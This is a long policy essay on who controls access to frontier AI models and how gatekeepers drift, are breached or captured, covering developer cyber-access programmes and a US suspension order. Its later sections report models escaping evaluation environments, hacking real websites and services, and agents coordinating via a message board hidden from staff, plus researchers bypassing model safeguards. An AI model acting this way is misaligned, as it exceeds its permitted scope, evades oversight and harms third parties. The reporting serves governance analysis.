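# Designing AI access regimes that survive trusted institutions becoming untrustworthy

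## Who controls access to advanced AI, and how those institutions can fail

An access regime is the set of rules and institutions that decide who may use a capable AI model, or the chips to run it, and on what terms. The strictest regimes cover frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Their gatekeepers (the institutions that can grant or deny access) include the companies that develop the models, government agencies that review them before release, auditors and evaluators who test them, and firms that supply chips and data centres. These gatekeepers hold their positions because other people rely on them to do a job honestly and well, and any of them can stop doing it. The problem is older than AI. Companies that vouch for the identity of websites, agencies that rate bonds and bodies that certify medical devices have all failed people who relied on them, and somebody then had to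 decide whether to remove, reform or keep the failed institution.

### Why anyone restricts access

Some abilities of AI models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both helpful and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair them and also helps criminals exploit them. A developer that can release a model only to everybody or to nobody must either accept the misuse or give up the benefits, a choice that *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes as the dual-use dilemma. Developers can avoid this choice by giving some users more access than others. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn that too much caution about access delays safety research and concentrates power over AI, while too little lets dangerous models spread worldwide with no way to recall them.

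Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled interface instead of giving them its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it on a suitable computer. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. Approved users sent text to a model on remote servers and got text back. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can monitor use, change the rules, and revoke access, but it can do almost none of this once users have downloaded the weights.

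Licensing moves the decision from the developer to the state. Nobody may release or sell the product without an agency's prior permission, as with a new medicine. The United States has no such law for AI models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 on frontier models sets up a voluntary review, and the legal forum Just Security notes that a mandatory one would need to be authorized by statute. In practice, though, OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 release with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the whole arrangement a de facto licensing system.

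Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to influence who can build or run advanced AI. The best-known example is export controls, which governments use to limit sales of AI chips to rival countries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why chips are easier to control than software. Large clusters of chips fill big buildings and draw a lot of power, so they are hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips because they are physical objects. Computing power is also easy to measure and report, and a few firms dominate several steps of chip manufacture.

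### One permission, link by link

Suppose a hospital group wants its security engineer to use a frontier model to look for flaws in the group's own software. The public version refuses much of this work, so the group applies to a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes. Whether the engineer gets access that is both safe and useful depends on people in at least five organisations.

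The developer has to check that the hospital and the engineer are who they claim to be, grant no more access than the job requires, watch for misuse, and cut off customers who break the rules, even if they pay well. It also has to stop its own staff from stealing the weights. A background check at hiring is not enough for that, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring, with new checks at intervals or whenever someone's access to sensitive material changes. One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in selling. Shevlane replies that governments or independent civil society bodies can set the standards that developers follow, but those institutions would then have to be trusted.

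The hospital must prevent others from using the login, use the model only on systems the hospital owns, and tell the developer when the engineer leaves. Access programmes tend to be vaguer about what happens after access is granted than about who gets it. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic programmes' public documents, found that they usually specified admission but often omitted or were unclear about accountability and how long access lasts.

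An outside evaluator tests whether the developer's safeguards work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators see model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. The developer would have to trust the evaluator with its secrets, and everyone else would have to trust the evaluator to report findings that the developer dislikes. A contract can secure secrecy, but independence is harder to secure because developers can currently influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. The paper proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. A private body that a government licenses or designates to do this work is called an independent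 verification organisation (IVO).

A government agency may examine the model before release and may also have a say in who receives it. It should apply the same criteria to every applicant, finish on time and keep what it learns from leaking. Outsiders can check little of this in the United States. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that a review may last up to thirty days, but nobody has defined when that period starts or what happens when it ends. It also reports that roughly 100 organisations have approved access under criteria the government has not published. The European Union's AI Office can also demand information and evaluate models, but its powers are set out in a published law. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this contrast arguably the heart of the matter.

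The last institutions that control access are the cloud supplier whose data centre runs the model and, behind it, the chipmaker. They have to know their customers, report very large users where the law requires it, and stop serving anyone who has lost permission, without reading the hospital's data. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls at this level can threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. Because so few firms make advanced chips, a customer they shut out has almost no other supplier.

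### Drift, breach and capture

Drift is a gradual change in an institution's aims, staff, funding or standards that makes it less fit for its role. Because the change is gradual, detecting it requires comparing mission statements, budgets, staff lists and the share of applicants who pass across several years. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States rebuilt its counterpart around national security. RUSI reads both changes as part of a wider move from safety towards security among the bodies that scrutinise AI. Whether this counts as drift depends on the role one has in mind. Such an institute may well get better at testing for cyberattack risks while becoming less useful to people who relied on it to study other harms.

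A breach is a theft, leak or misuse that shows an institution did not protect what others entrusted to it. Unlike drift, a breach happens at a particular time, and it tends to leave evidence such as login records, copied files or complaints from people who were harmed. But the institution usually holds most of this evidence and has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

A gatekeeper is captured when it serves those it should check, or a political patron, instead of the public. A captured agency can follow every procedure and lose no files, and each of its approvals may look defensible alone. The evidence is in patterns, such as which applicants succeed, who pays the gatekeeper, and where its officials worked before and go next. Outsiders need to see the agency's decisions to find these patterns. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White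 House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without releasing it. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read it but open-source developers mostly had not. This does not prove capture, since the large companies would gain from an early look at the rules whatever the officials intended. RUSI worries that the government can also pressure developers into concessions one at a time, because without a shared standard each developer bargains with it alone.

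### Entrenchment

People may know that a gatekeeper has failed and still leave it in place. This can happen through entrenchment, in which dependence on an institution grows until removing it would do more harm than tolerating it. If an evaluator certifies one frontier model out of twenty, an accreditation body can strike it off with little effect on the market. If the same evaluator certifies eighteen of the twenty, striking it off leaves hospitals, banks and public offices with uncertified models, so the accreditation body will probably just reprimand it, even if its conduct is the same. Customers of AI developers discovered their own dependence in June 2026, when the US government suspended two Anthropic models. In De Mooy's account, the suspension showed them that a government decision could switch off a critical supplier without warning or any defined path to reinstatement.

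Entrenchment can also come from how a regime assigns the power to remove participants. A developer that runs its own access programme can revoke a user's access, and users have no equivalent power over the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that structured access, staged release and gated downloads are all decisions a developer makes about its own interface. If the developer becomes untrustworthy, only the developer itself can act. An agency that judges models by criteria only it can read is in much the same position. De Mooy fears that a process resting on White House discretion will become the permanent structure of AI governance. That seems plausible even without bad faith, because companies hire staff and schedule releases around whatever procedure exists.

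### Five abilities

How well an access regime handles a failed gatekeeper depends on whether it can detect the failure, withdraw trust, set time limits on trust, replace the institution, and hear appeals from the people affected.

Detection requires records that the institution under suspicion cannot rewrite. One example is a transparency log, a public list that accepts additions but that nobody can secretly alter, so outsiders can check what a gatekeeper did. Detection also has to keep up with developers' constant changes to their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose combining periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a serious incident or a new release.

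When an institution fails, someone else needs both the legal power and the practical means to revoke its permission. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could cancel an auditor's accreditation. Another option is threshold approval, which requires at least k of n separate parties to consent to an action. If k is more than one and less than n, no single captured party can order or block a revocation alone.

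Revoking a permission still requires someone to act against its current holder, whereas a permission with an expiry date lapses if nobody acts. Under a requalification rule, a permission ends on a set date unless its holder passes a new examination. A sunset clause likewise ends a law or power unless the legislature renews it. De Mooy proposes a similar trigger for the US review process, which would return the question to Congress if the reviewing authority keeps failing to report.

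An end date puts little pressure on an institution if nobody else can do its work. Brundage and colleagues want many more audit providers soon, though they admit that rapid growth could lower quality. Shevlane has suggested a central hub that would host models from many developers and decide on access by common standards. Small developers would benefit, but the hub itself would become very hard to replace.

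A right of appeal protects people from wrongful refusal or withdrawal of access. It also helps detect failures, since rejected applicants have a strong motive to find out what went wrong. De Mooy asks for a written explanation, a specified way to get restrictions lifted, and a hearing before a different authority. Kembery and colleagues ask developers to publish in advance the criteria for rolling back access. But hearing every appeal before acting slows the response and leaves any dangerous permission in force until the hearing ends.

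### How long a failure lasts

Exposure time is how long an institution keeps its privileges after it has stopped deserving them. Suppose that examiners visit every T years, that each examination catches a failure with probability q, and that the failure begins at a random point between two visits. The next visit is then half an interval away on average, which gives T/2. That visit may miss the failure. The average number of misses before a catch is (1 − q)/q, and every miss costs another T years, so

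expected exposure time = T/2 + T(1 − q)/q

If an institution is examined every three years and each examination has a 50% chance of catching a failure, the average time before a failure is caught is 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 years. Annual examinations with the same 50% chance reduce the average to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 years, the same as perfect examinations every three years.

| Years between examinations | Every failure caught | Half caught | A quarter caught |
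|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 10.5 years |
| 5 | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 17.5 years |

The formula assumes that examinations are independent, so a failure missed once is just as likely to be found next time. A captured examiner breaks that assumption. Suppose one examiner misses any given failure half the time by chance, while a captured examiner always reports failures at half of the institutions and never reports them at the other half, which are clients or allies. Both catch half of the failures on a first visit. With visits every three years, failures last an average of 4.5 years under the first examiner. Under the captured examiner, half end after an average of 1.5 years and the rest never end. Sending the captured examiner every month would not shorten failures at the protected institutions, but sending a different examiner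 would, as would setting an expiry date that the examiner cannot waive.

The arithmetic also stops at discovery. If hearings and handover take another year, exposure lasts another year.

### What downloadable models do to every access regime

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and no gatekeeper can revoke the copy afterwards. These models trail the best closed models by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on 3 December 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index of AI ability. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached those scores sooner with models they kept private, in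 which case the true lag is longer.

The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts open-weight models' average lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in October. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. RUSI is warier of such figures and stresses that the tools around a model and the skill of its operator also matter a great deal. But a model that trails by half a year can still do damage. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the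 update.

Chip controls are somewhat more effective than controls on models because a downloaded model still needs hardware to run, though Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialised models could be dangerous with little computing power. For most abilities, restriction delays wider access by months, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it. The hospital's engineer can use a half-year lead to repair the hospital's software before attackers can download an equally capable model.

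The lag also indicates how quickly a regime has to notice a bad gatekeeper. An annual examination that catches every failure leaves each one in place for six months on average, about as long as the lag in cybersecurity. If each examination catches only half of failures, examinations must take place every four months to achieve the same average. On a three-year cycle, the abilities that a gatekeeper mishandled will usually be free to download by the time anyone finds out, and the gatekeeper will by then control newer and stronger models.

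## Access programmes run by AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide which security workers may use the more dangerous abilities of their models. Both started with cybersecurity, where a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" does not reveal its purpose, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened the programme in February 2026. Automated filters already screened everyone's requests for signs of an attack, but they also hindered legitimate security work. Individuals who proved their identity would be blocked less often, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only tier. The rules still forbade stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

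In April OpenAI said it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers, the top one offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests and can examine finished software without its source code. In the announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised to rely on "clear, objective criteria" and automate its checks over time, because it did not think it right to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight were banks or asset managers, and most of the others were large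 technology or security firms.

The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the filters on some general models for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to an attack. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for offensive tasks, such as building an exploit (a working attack) to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models carry out advanced requests of this kind. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0%. On this measure, a mistaken Red approval helps an attacker far more than a mistaken Blue approval, which adds very little. By late November OpenAI took applications for Red only from organisations, and it required a further approval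 for its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber.

An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check, and sign in with a physical security key, a small device whose credentials nobody can copy. For organisations, the identity company Persona runs a business check. OpenAI then reviews their suitability itself, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Applicants may have to describe their planned defensive work. They may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass access on to customers. Red customers must use a company-wide sign-in system, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts connections only from listed internet addresses.

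OpenAI's published criteria are less objective than the April promise suggests. They include identity and trust checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Reviewers can settle the identity and trust checks with documents, but two honest reviewers could easily disagree about an applicant's ability to strengthen the ecosystem. OpenAI does not state in its help pages how it weighs the factors or what share of applicants pass.

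An individual can lose access by letting the paid plan lapse, switching off the required account protection or removing the last qualifying key. OpenAI may also revoke access for other, unspecified "eligibility or policy" reasons. In its current rules, OpenAI refers to a revocation notice identifying the requirement that changed. The user can then fix the problem and reapply, with no guarantee of success. Support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. In August OpenAI said that verification allowed no retries or appeals. By November people could try again if the system offered them another attempt, but there was still no named reviewer or deadline for an answer.

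The help pages give no expiry date for approvals. However, one rule worked like requalification: every existing individual user had to register a hardware key by a deadline or lose access. OpenAI set the deadline at 1 September and later moved it to 1 October.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. Its Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, gave a group of companies early access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

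Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). New partners first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The two Anthropic pages do not list those requirements or explain how a partner could lose its place, whether it would get notice, or how it could object. Partners' contracts may include such terms, but a company that Anthropic passed over cannot see what it would have had to do differently.

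A second route, the Cyber Verification Program, accepts applications. It first relaxed safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and now covers Mythos models too. Applicants can seek one of two levels, Defense Access or Red Team Access. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval letter sent to one customer in September, covers a single account and only the uses the customer had described. Anthropic reserves the right to revoke or narrow the permission if it decides the customer has exceeded those limits.

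To check for that, Anthropic needs to see what customers do. It keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an upcoming system that would run automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. The same page says that Mythos 5.2 and the public model Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky work, so when Anthropic vets a customer, it is deciding whether that customer may use the model with fewer safeguards.

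### The removals of August 2026

Five security researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost access to OpenAI's programme, and OpenAI blamed a technical error. Summaries of the news in August could give the impression that OpenAI had removed them deliberately. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, an automated digest of press reports, put the training pause and the loss of access in one headline, though its text separates them.

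On 19 August several people wrote on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that their Daybreak Blue access had vanished. The application page asked them to start verification again, as if they had never applied. Some had held access for weeks, and one for a single day. They said they had received no warning. OpenAI later replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would get an email asking them to verify again.

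Some of them did worse on the second check than on the first. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reports having worked with Blue for more than a month before losing access. Support confirmed that the technical issue had caused the loss and told the user to reapply. The new check returned "ineligible", and Support then said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. Others reported that the system locked them out after three failed attempts. These accounts don't show how many users regained access without trouble, because forum threads attract people whose problems remain unsolved.

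OpenAI apologised for what it called "our error" and said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. This explanation can be read in two ways. The fault may have wiped out valid approvals, in which case the people who then failed the second check suffered twice from the same mistake. Or it may have let in people who never properly qualified, in which case the removals corrected the mistake. A log of approvals and removals, with reasons, would let an outside reviewer find out which happened.

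Earlier complaints were similar. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, a user said they lost access after almost two months and cancelled a subscription because Support could not help. OpenAI eventually apologised for leaving that thread without a useful update. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user whose paid plan had lapsed said they paid again and then failed the identity check they had once passed.

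OpenAI's help pages don't name an outside body that can review such a decision. EU data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions, so a national data protection authority could in principle take up a complaint. An American user would probably have to sue, even though OpenAI never promised to provide the service.

### Reaching Mythos through a contractor

OpenAI shut out some people it had approved, whereas Anthropic failed to keep out a small group of unauthorised users. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group, from a private Discord channel, got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's web address using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the training company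 Mercor. Citing Bloomberg, Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that the group still had access and had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks.

Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). If Bloomberg's account is right, the exposure time was at least two weeks, and Anthropic's statement does not indicate that its own monitoring detected the group before journalists did. The vetting of Glasswing partners such as Apple or JPMorganChase had no bearing on this access, since the group never posed as a partner. Prosecutors could pursue the intruders, but only Anthropic and its contractor could close the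 route they had used.

As access programmes grow, they add more ways to reach models through other companies. OpenAI's partner scheme now lets approved companies build its security models into products and services for their own clients, and Amazon's cloud also offers Daybreak to customers whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI had warned in April that it may know less about the user, setting and purpose of a request when people reach its models through another company's platform.

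### When the testers lose control

Outside evaluators often get more freedom with a model than any customer does, because they need to find out what it can do with its safeguards off. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two such evaluators in which models reached beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack.

To make an evaluation resemble a real attack, Britain's AI Security Institute gave the models internet access. It told them which simulated networks to target but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet. It identified 19 events in which models went outside the permitted area, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. The evaluation started on 25 July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on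 3 August.

Irregular, a private testing company, meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration mistake connected it to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site. Meta disclosed a similar case that month, also after an outside tester's configuration mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

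This account comes mostly from OpenAI, which had reason to emphasise the testers' configurations over the behaviour of its models. But the institute published its own account, and Irregular reported its mistake to OpenAI. Both were competent organisations whose safety arrangements had not kept up with the models. Neither had become dishonest or come under anyone else's control, so conflict-of-interest rules would not catch this kind of failure.

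OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope, monitoring and stopping conditions of outside tests. It can also stop sending models to a tester it no longer trusts, but a developer could use the same power against a tester whose findings it disliked. The AI Security Institute answers to British ministers and Parliament. The testing company Irregular answers mainly to the developers that hire it, unless a law on mandatory audits puts it under a regulator.

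### When the developer changes

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been cooperating for months through a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads".

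OpenAI's handling of an unreleased model called Astra is the best evidence that a developer can restrain itself. The company's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, committed it to pause development of any model that reached "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached that level, paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. Under its new procedures, automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must stop the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI expected the controls to add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training.

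But OpenAI also writes the framework, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and judges whether its own fixes are good enough. It can change the framework too. In April 2025 it revised the text to let itself adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly, which is better than making it quietly, but customers and the public still have no vote on it. By late November 2026, models with the Astra name were on OpenAI's access list, with standard safeguards for ordinary users and fewer refusals for Red customers. OpenAI may have had good grounds for releasing them, but under its framework it is also the one that decides when it has dealt with the danger.

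Employees are likely to notice drift before anyone else. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Press reports described an alleged disclosure to an outside AI safety organisation. The three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). In an open letter to the company's safety committees, they denied any mishandling and wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) also reports OpenAI's response that the decision was unrelated to their raising safety concerns.

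Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who has watched colleagues lose their jobs over alleged contact with an outside safety group has a reason to keep quiet. The letter went to committees inside OpenAI, and the company has no obvious way to prove to the public that it handled the dispute fairly.

Governments can act against a developer from outside. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). A lawsuit can force a company to make documents public, which no user of Daybreak could do. But it is slow. The state filed about four months after the attack, and filing does not reduce the company's power. The federal government acted within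 days in June, when it ordered restrictions that made Anthropic take two models offline. OpenAI, which was then limiting a new model to customers the administration had approved, objected to making such a process "the long-term default" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

### Should developers hold this power?

Developers can move fast. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, and by then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It is hard to imagine a licensing agency expanding access that quickly. Delay matters because open-weight models are about half a year behind in cybersecurity, so two months would use up a third of the lead. The August removals show the drawback of this speed. OpenAI withdrew access within a day, and some of the people it removed in "error" could not get back in.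 A gatekeeper that can remove users within hours on its own suspicions should also have to correct its mistakes within days.

Developers also know their models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and few public agencies could keep an up-to-date list of such differences. But knowing the model does not help much in judging applicants. A professional body could judge at least as well as OpenAI whether somebody is a genuine penetration tester (a person whom clients pay to attack their systems).

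Structured access lets a developer revoke access instantly. This works against users whom the developer can see and has identified as a problem, but it did not protect Mythos Preview from people who got in through a contractor and went unnoticed for days.

Critics of private gatekeeping can first object that the criteria are secret. A developer can fairly reply that a full checklist would teach impostors what to fake. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, an essay by a security practitioner, compares the AI programmes to the checks that banks make on their customers. Banks also keep some of their fraud checks private, but they work under laws that regulators enforce. An AI developer could keep its fraud tests secret and still publish how many applicants it refuses, for what broad reasons, and how refusal rates differ between large firms and individuals.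 Those figures would help outsiders spot favouritism and would be of little use to a criminal.

The influence of commercial interest on access is harder to judge. Amazon and Google, which were Glasswing launch partners, also invest in Anthropic. But they run much of the world's computing infrastructure, so a neutral body would probably have picked them too. OpenAI states that buying its products does not guarantee access to Daybreak. A developer whose model enabled a major attack would lose far more than a subscription fee, so it has a reason to be strict with unknown individuals. It has less reason to be strict with a bank that spends millions, and the published terms provide the least evidence of strictness towards such customers.

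Developers can defend the lack of an appeal by saying that hearing every refused applicant would overwhelm them, and that a competitor may accept the people they turn away. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that Anthropic's programme had accepted them at once, while OpenAI's kept refusing them and its support team had no way to escalate the case. However, a second programme can make up for the first one's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones. Both companies use Persona to check identities, so an error there could shut the same person out of both programmes.

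## The US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off their users within hours. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. The restrictions lasted 18 days. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

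### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and code-breaking service, sets the threshold. A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else. It then works with officials to select "trusted partners" who get the model early. A draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

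In section 3(c) of the order, Trump said he did not intend to create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models, so developers need no permission under the order to release one. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials unfairly leave off a partner list cannot sue under it. The order has no expiry date.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, eight weeks before the agencies' deadline for designing the review. The two were the same model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. The public got Fable 5, and selected partners in Project Glasswing got the less restricted Mythos 5.

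Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

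The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked all users from both models. The models were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

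The department aimed its order at foreigners, but the developer could not identify them, so every American customer lost access too. Some of those customers may not have known they depended on Fable. Greenberg Traurig told companies to look for sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that called the models in the background. It also warned that switching models might require new checks on security and customer contracts.

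### A secret letter to one company

The US government normally publishes its export rules as lists of goods, buyers and destinations that need a licence. With an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can instead privately tell one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence, without consulting the public first. The bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth because it covered foreign nationals of every country at once.

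Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that this legal basis fits the order poorly. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order also applied to citizens of allied countries, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

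Even if the models count as controlled technology, Commerce still has to show that answering a question is an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable users get replies to their requests but never see the weights or the source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

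Commerce has two possible answers. The first is that access may eventually transfer some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the replies, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay casts doubt on this argument, because the rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The second, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), is that a model's output might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but he pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Supporters would hardly have needed the bill if existing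 law clearly covered remote access.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not a release. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which removed most of the reason for a court to decide the question.

Anthropic had few good ways to appeal, and it negotiated instead. It could apply for the licence or ask the department to reconsider, but officials in the department that had sent the letter would decide either request. It could also sue, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, so a challenger mostly has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

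### How dangerous was the flaw?

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

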